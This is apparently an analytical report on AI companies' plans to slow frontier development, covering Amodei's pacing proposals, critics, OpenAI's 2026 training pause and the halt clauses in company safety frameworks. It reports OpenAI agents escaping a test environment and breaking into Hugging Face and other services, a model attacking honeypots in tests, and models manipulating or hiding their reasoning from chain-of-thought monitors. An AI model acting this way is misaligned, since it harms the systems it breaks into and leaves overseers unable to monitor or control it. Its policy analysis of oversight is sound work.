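### Three steps, one of them taken alone

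Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess alignment, including during training | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The whole industry, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult |
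| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them | Rival states |

Anthropic's unilateral promise therefore covers inspection. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its commitments on pacing, but their presence does not require it to slow down. The limits on speed are in the other two steps, which Anthropic cannot take alone.

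Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This leaves open what happens if a company takes the time and still cannot align its model. If it could not proceed without the evaluators' confirmation, the rule would amount to a halt, which Amodei's definition seems to exclude.

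Parekh reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the proposal within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Two months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that pacing was undefined ("no one knows what that means") and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one.

### Handing the decision to governments

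Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to go public. A shared limit on the pace of development might benefit such a company by helping it keep its lead.

Amodei's November essay contains something of an answer. In a passage quoted in Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wrote that nobody should rely on big technology companies to police themselves "as a complete solution". A single defector could put the public at risk, he argued, even if Anthropic and most of its competitors behaved safely. He proposed five principles for legislation:

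1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or its training.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement.
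5. The law would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let the government act before release, which closes the gap in his June proposal. The fifth, according to Parekh, would block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic had dropped that rule for itself in February, and nine months later Amodei wanted to make it law for everyone. This is consistent with the company's argument that one developer stopping by itself achieves little.

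A government could decide badly, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers such judgements to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

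A harder problem is that the dangerous systems Amodei expects could well exist before the law does. His September warning of 6 to 12 months puts them between March and September 2027. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but a public affairs professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act. Until a law took effect, the public would have to rely on whatever the companies had promised.

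### "We would stop"

In the November essay, Amodei makes one promise about what would happen if alignment fell behind capability. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that safe AI is possible, and adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

| Question | The September plan | "We would stop" |
|---|---|---|
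| What triggers it? | Nothing further, since he thinks slowing is already necessary | Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely |
| Who decides? | Companies and governments together, with evaluators checking | "We" |
| What does the company do? | It increases capability more slowly, at no stated rate | It stops |
| What allows work to resume? | Evaluators confirm that it has taken adequate time over alignment and safeguards | No condition |
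| What happens if it does not comply? | Evaluators can report it | Nothing |

"Stop" is a stronger word than anything in Anthropic's current policy, which says the company would "strongly consider" pausing. But the condition for stopping is unlikely to be met, because Anthropic would have to conclude that alignment has no solution. A company is much more likely to find that it cannot align its next model and expects to need, say, five more years of research. The condition would not apply then, because the company would still believe that someone could build AI safely one day. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the claim that stopping is infeasible, unless Amodei means that one company can stop even though the world cannot.

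Since the trigger is a belief, it matters how firmly Anthropic holds it and why. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. He calls Amodei's view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which good work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that this will carry over to superintelligence. He also thinks Amodei has to hold the view because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

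Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice, job candidates and customers reward the company for it, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by staying at the front, and that the benefit doesn't justify this if the practices at the "top" are still inadequate.

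Amodei concedes part of this, admitting that being ahead accelerates the whole field and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. He defends Anthropic by saying that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed. The concession matters for any contingency plan, because if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, it loses less by slowing down than its argument against stopping unilaterally suggests.

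Lifland rejects the premise that a pause is undesirable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei expects one or two extra years to make a great difference, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, longer than any American lead could last.

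### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his fourth principle, the most specific, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a range. At one end is using AI to filter data or make calculations on chips more efficient, which companies have done for years. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which each model would build the next without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may be able to do this soon, but that any company would be ill-advised to go that far.

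He suggests a waiting period to separate the two. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This would give the company time to discover a flaw in the model before it shaped its successor.

A hypothetical example shows why a fixed wait limits the speed of development. Suppose a new model takes 180 days to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before.

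| Wait before each generation starts | Time to build six generations | Time for the sixth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | 6 days |
| 14 days | 438 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 714 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 894 days | 96 days |

Without a wait between model generations, new ones soon arrive faster than anyone could test them. A wait hardly matters at first, when building a generation takes six months anyway, but it sets a minimum interval that further acceleration cannot shorten. In practice, a wait would delay progress less than this suggests, because people and older models could keep working during it. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

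In his estimate, he generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to use a frontier-advancing model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. Safety and security work can go ahead. The rule is clear about when it applies and what it requires, but after 14 days Anthropic may use the model for capability research whether or not it has learned anything reassuring about it.

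Häggström, a mathematician, calculated that the rule would gain 84 days, generously assuming six more generations before AI escaped human control and no progress during the waits. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and that Amodei should therefore have adopted the longer wait unilaterally. Lifland views the rule more favorably, calling the 14 days "non-negligible" and useful practice. He expects them to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, if Anthropic keeps the rule throughout. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Amodei says Anthropic may extend the shorter wait.

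Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

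The postponement may hurt Anthropic much more than it helps everyone else. Lifland estimates from his model that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Still, Karnofsky had doubted that a safety policy would make any leading company slow down significantly by itself, and Anthropic postponed a training run partly for the sake of alignment, with no rule requiring it. Because there is no rule, nobody outside the company can say what would count as satisfactory in January.

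The other measures may matter more. According to Parekh, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its pause in general releases would last until it improved the filters that stop misuse, but better filters would not help with a misaligned model inside the company. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end any of them without breaking its word.

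### Looking for a measurable trigger

Most of these proposals depend on someone knowing how capable a model is. In November, Pachocki published a record of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

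Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and error to do tasks well. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

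OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. Suppose companies had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89, an invented limit:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index | Would the limit have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed two models that were more capable. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

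Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These steps would be real progress on the trigger for slowing down, since a company that misses one sign of danger might catch another. But Pachocki's rule also needs a milestone for understanding and monitoring, which is harder to set, and Kaplan's measures don't provide one.

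Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to fill the blank column. Anthropic reports how well it oversees its agents' actions, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and the division of computing power. Such measures can be hard to interpret even with good access. METR found that much of the confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could plausibly be read in several ways.

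Lifland proposes limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, so that no one has to judge whether a model is safe. The limit would still require a definition of capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That would be difficult to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and the public's access to models. They prefer a narrower definition that still errs towards counting too much, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capability work.

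## OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into four other services. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It had to choose which work to stop before the industry had agreed on what counts as capability research. Altman had written that the company would act if capability advanced faster than safety, but had not said how, and OpenAI's response to the escape is the best evidence of what he meant.

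### From the shutdown to the release

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it with restrictions |
| 20 July to early August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
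| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI mainly restricted reinforcement learning (RL), during which a model often has access to tools and networks, but it did not stop all RL. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed the halted work item by item to decide what could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the computing power that Astra's RL experiments used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards.

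OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the restart. The run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back probably delayed them more than Astra itself. If the hold began with the July shutdown, it lasted 39 days, nearly as long as Anthropic's later six-week postponement. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI imposed the July restrictions because its models had already done harm outside the company. Astra had played no part in that harm, and OpenAI slowed it in August because of test results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded only the night before that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards on similar grounds. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the Astra slowdown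 may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

OpenAI was vaguer about the conditions for resuming the large run. On 18 August it wrote that it was first using smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not say what results would be good enough. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and published some test results on 1 September. One test planted honeypots, tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

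These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say how many honeypot trials it ran. If it ran 300, a model that attacked in 1% of cases would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. In Astra's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may recognise a test, which limits what the results show. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the pause may have done more to test and contain the model than to align it.

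### What the framework required

OpenAI slowed Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a model needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

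| Question | The framework's rule for critical cyber capability | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Acted when it could not rule this out, and confirmed it 25 days later |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Named no person or committee in its announcements |
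| What does the company do? | "Halt further development" | Paused the Astra work that did not meet the new controls |
| What allows work to resume? | OpenAI specifies safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Put new requirements in place and restarted the large run |
| What happens if it does not comply? | OpenAI investigates and takes "corrective action" | Reported no breach |

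Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development, which is stricter than pausing whatever fails a new security rule.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it didn't have to halt while the model was only possibly Critical. For models that OpenAI expects to reach the threshold, the framework calls for additional safeguards instead. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had stricter controls that it could call its Critical standard. But the rule is weak because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified its standards, so OpenAI can avoid halting by writing them quickly enough. A separate rule requires OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI also decides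 whether it has done so.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 review, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical using the 2025 definition. OpenAI therefore worked out many of the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had one.

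OpenAI's July pause in response to the incident went further than its framework required. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to stop training. OpenAI's response to Astra, however, was arguably less strict than the framework required.

The most complete rule OpenAI published that summer applies to individual training runs and tests. For models at least as capable as Sol, automated monitors now watch all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they send an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI published no rule this definite for when it would stop developing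 more capable models altogether.

### When a rival is less careful

Under the framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

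This clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which also applied when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that the narrower clause was among the passages criticized when the framework came out.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a rival's stop only 20%. OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 25% and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that this added little risk overall, because criminals could already use the rival's model. If every careful company had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company.

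The argument is much weaker for misalignment. A criminal who cannot use one company's model can turn to another's, but a rival's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into somebody's network. The clause does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment, and OpenAI did not invoke it in its announcements about Astra.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI published figures on how its chip allocation changed when it restricted one model. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, on top of the decline that followed the July shutdown. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

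OpenAI did not say how large Astra's share had been, but these three numbers are enough to work it out. Let *A* be Astra's allocation just before the new restrictions and *B* the allocation to all other models in the analysis. The rise in *B* made up 85% of the fall in *A*:

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A* = 0.503*A*

So *B* = 2.93*A*, and Astra's share of the total was 1 ÷ (1 + 2.93), or about 25%. The net loss was 0.592*A* − 0.503*A* = 0.089*A*. Divided by the original total of 3.93*A*, that is a fall of about 2.3%. In units that set the original total at 100:

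| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The result is approximate because OpenAI said only "about 85 percent", but it does not vary much with the exact figure. The total fell by 3.2% if the true offset was 80%, and by 1.4% if it was 90%. It would have fallen by 15% if OpenAI had left the chips idle.

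The Next Web took the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. The figures do show that pausing one model need not reduce total training and experimentation. OpenAI says the same, and adds that researchers reported finding other uses for the chips. It thinks future discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with computing power that new controls free up.

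The restriction may still have served its purpose. OpenAI imposed it because Astra in particular might be dangerous, and work on Astra fell by more than half. Moving the chips to less capable models was reasonable if the aim was to contain Astra. The same move would undermine a pause meant to slow the company's overall progress, because researchers can develop a training method on one model and then apply it to the next.

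The figures also give little information about the effect of the July pause. OpenAI reported a "sharp decline" in computing power for RL after 20 July but gave no number in the text, and the 2.3% is measured from the level just before 7 August. If, hypothetically, the July measures had already cut the total from 100 to 60, the August restrictions would have reduced it only to about 59, but the combined cut would have been about 41%.

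The analysis covers one week and only some RL workloads, so it does not measure how much compute OpenAI used for pretraining or for serving customers. The number of chips also does not measure how useful the work was. Researchers who had planned an important Astra experiment might have used the chips for something they cared about much less. Some of the other work may have been safety research, which OpenAI was moving into the secure environments first.

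OpenAI's experiment count is another sign that research continued. In August its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. This record does not mean that OpenAI was progressing faster than ever, because its computing power had also grown and several small experiments can take the place of one large run.

### How costly the restraint was

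OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish how much it spent. To meet the standards, it interrupted training on the models it planned to sell next, delayed a large training run for weeks, and had its engineers rebuild its training environments.

The new monitoring uses extra computing power whenever the models it covers are running. OpenAI estimates the increase at roughly 20%, so with a fixed number of chips the company could run those models only about 83% (100 ÷ 120) as much as before. OpenAI also monitors Astra when customers use it with tools, so part of the extra computing power grows with sales.

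OpenAI accepted these costs while its closest competitor, Anthropic, did not pause. According to Axios, Anthropic had said days earlier that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to avoid delays. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

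OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can sometimes slow down alone without falling behind its competitors. It released Astra less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model the world's most intelligent. But a slowdown this short is a weak test, because the risk of falling behind competitors, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause, matters more in a delay of many months. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also warned in August that the pause might not last under commercial pressure.

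### Two posts on 6 September

Three days after it released Astra, OpenAI published two posts about how AI was changing its own research. In the one on research acceleration, it reported that its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day its human researchers worked. The ratio had been below one before June. It measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such numbers suggest. People still did nearly all the high-level planning.

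OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it said it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Its clearest promise about that possibility was that whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will "respond appropriately", including by slowing or stopping the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

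This promise is stronger than OpenAI's earlier statements because it covers development as well as release, and because OpenAI commits to act without waiting for the rest of the field. OpenAI described the July pause as an example of the promise in action.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, similarly promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He thinks this might be necessary because developers grow an AI system more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and nobody can fully describe how the result works. Developers therefore cannot be sure that the values a model shows in training will carry over to new situations. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected one limit, against manipulating people, but crossed others.

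Pachocki does not expect a good theory of this problem soon, so he relies heavily on checking how models behave. OpenAI's main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

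OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model behaved better than Sol in tests but was harder to monitor. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring.

This could be the basis for a trigger, but neither post gives one. OpenAI does not say how much risk is unacceptable, and Pachocki does not say when withholding scaling would be needed. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", which could mean weeks or years. Yet OpenAI can evidently measure monitoring well enough to tell that Astra is worse than Sol. It could plant misbehaviour in tests, publish the share its monitors catch, and promise not to start a larger training run if that share falls below, say, 95%.

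OpenAI could have used a number already in its Preparedness Framework, where one of the Critical thresholds for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is taking only four weeks to make an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3. If it reached this threshold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In the research-acceleration post, OpenAI describes how long agents run, how much researchers spend on them and how many experiments they do, but not how close it is to the fivefold pace.

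The posts also differ on the burden of proof. OpenAI's promise applies when it finds that the risk is unacceptable, so somebody has to discover the danger. Pachocki writes that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", which would require OpenAI to have good evidence of safety before it continues. OpenAI moved closer to Pachocki's version in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on the framework.

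Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the remedy for powerful AI would be more powerful AI. The argument need not be circular if a developer gives defenders access first, and OpenAI did limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Contingency planning is difficult because this reason to continue and the reason to stop both get stronger as AI gets more dangerous. Pachocki says that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, but gives no rule for choosing between continuing and stopping.

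He also thinks OpenAI's restraint would not be enough. He wants governments to turn voluntary policies such as the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into mandatory safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Neither post mentions the charter's stop-and-assist clause.

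### A pause with rivals

That week, Altman told employees that OpenAI could potentially coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other companies, though some might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published his own plan for pacing the next day, 12 September.

Altman reportedly said that OpenAI could coordinate, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause if named rivals did. The report of his remark also does not cover what OpenAI would do if those rivals refused. Pachocki's word "unilaterally" implies that OpenAI might still hold back, but neither he nor Altman specified the circumstances. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the United States could not pause because China would not, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI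 race*.

Some researchers thought OpenAI and Anthropic were still moving much too fast. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that week and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon objected to the goal itself, which he described as a race to self-improving superintelligence, so a few weeks of better security would not address his objection. Other critics objected to the length of OpenAI's pause.

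Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing about regulation in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI's policy chief responded to the wider debate in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), saying that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI could support a national law and still oppose a particular state one, but Bores's example is a reason to judge the company by the bills it supports.

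OpenAI's safety staff may have had more immediate influence. By mid-August the company had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams, among others. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the risk of losing researchers gave OpenAI a reason to pause that does not appear in its framework. That risk can restrain the company only while it needs those people and they know enough to object.

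Freedman expected the length and strength of the companies' efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. OpenAI did face market pressure. Within about a week of Astra's release, customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

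## Halt clauses in other companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI slowed Astra under its own framework, and it had also signed a broader promise along with most of its competitors. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to the UK government, which worked with South Korea to secure the agreement.

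*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, summarizes the terms. Each company would publish a safety framework and, before the next summit, in France in early 2025, state the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable". It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

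The Seoul promise addresses one of the five questions well, what the company does, because it covers development as well as release. It let each company choose its own trigger, so a company that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop. Outsiders could hardly judge a company that published no thresholds.

More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that twelve signatories had published a framework. It named six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba, also from China, had neither signed nor published a framework. METR's *Common Elements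 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the same month, also counted twelve companies with a published policy, none of them Chinese.

There was therefore no Chinese halt clause to compare with the American ones at the end of 2025. That absence affects the American clauses because several companies judge their own models partly by what other available models can do.

### What a full score would take

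Six researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, wrote the December 2025 evaluation. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, using seven possible marks from 0% to 100%. A mark of 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps. They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and expected low scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

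OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% on halting development, but they lost marks for different reasons. OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical thresholds but did not say whether it would withdraw a model that people were already using. Anthropic promised to pause training but was vaguer about deployment. Meta's promise depended on a comparison with existing capabilities, and xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down.

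These faults show most of what a company would need to do to score 100%. It would have to say in advance which capabilities are dangerous and how strong the safeguards against each must be. If it could not meet that standard, it would have to stop until it could. It would also have to write "will" instead of "may", cover models already in use, and judge a model by the harm it could do, regardless of what other models could do.

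Even that clause might never take effect. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. Without a number, a company can always say its safeguards are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also checks only whether a commitment exists, not how well it is designed, so a company could earn a high score with a threshold that no model would reach for years.

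SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. But G42 scored 25% or less on halting, so the connection does not seem to have helped it there.

The scores are now out of date. Anthropic earned much of its 50% for a promise to pause, which it has since withdrawn. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also replaced the versions that SaferAI scored. A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found in July that companies had updated their frameworks but that enforcement was weak and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The index covers safety practices much more broadly and does not appear to score halt clauses separately.

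### What five companies promise now

Microsoft has the plainest clause. The company says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. The framework's list of changes since 2025 does not mention this sentence, so it was probably already there when SaferAI gave Microsoft 25% or less, which suggests that firm wording alone earned few marks. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates approve deployment, but the company does not say who would order a pause in development.

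The clause gives some formal backing to Suleyman's promise to stop, but it lacks his requirement that Microsoft first prove a system safe.

Meta has moved closer to Suleyman's version. Its *Frontier AI Framework* said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, drops the word "stop" from that promise. It says Meta will continue developing a critical model only if the company has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". This is less blunt but arguably stricter, because Meta must have evidence that the safeguards work before it continues.

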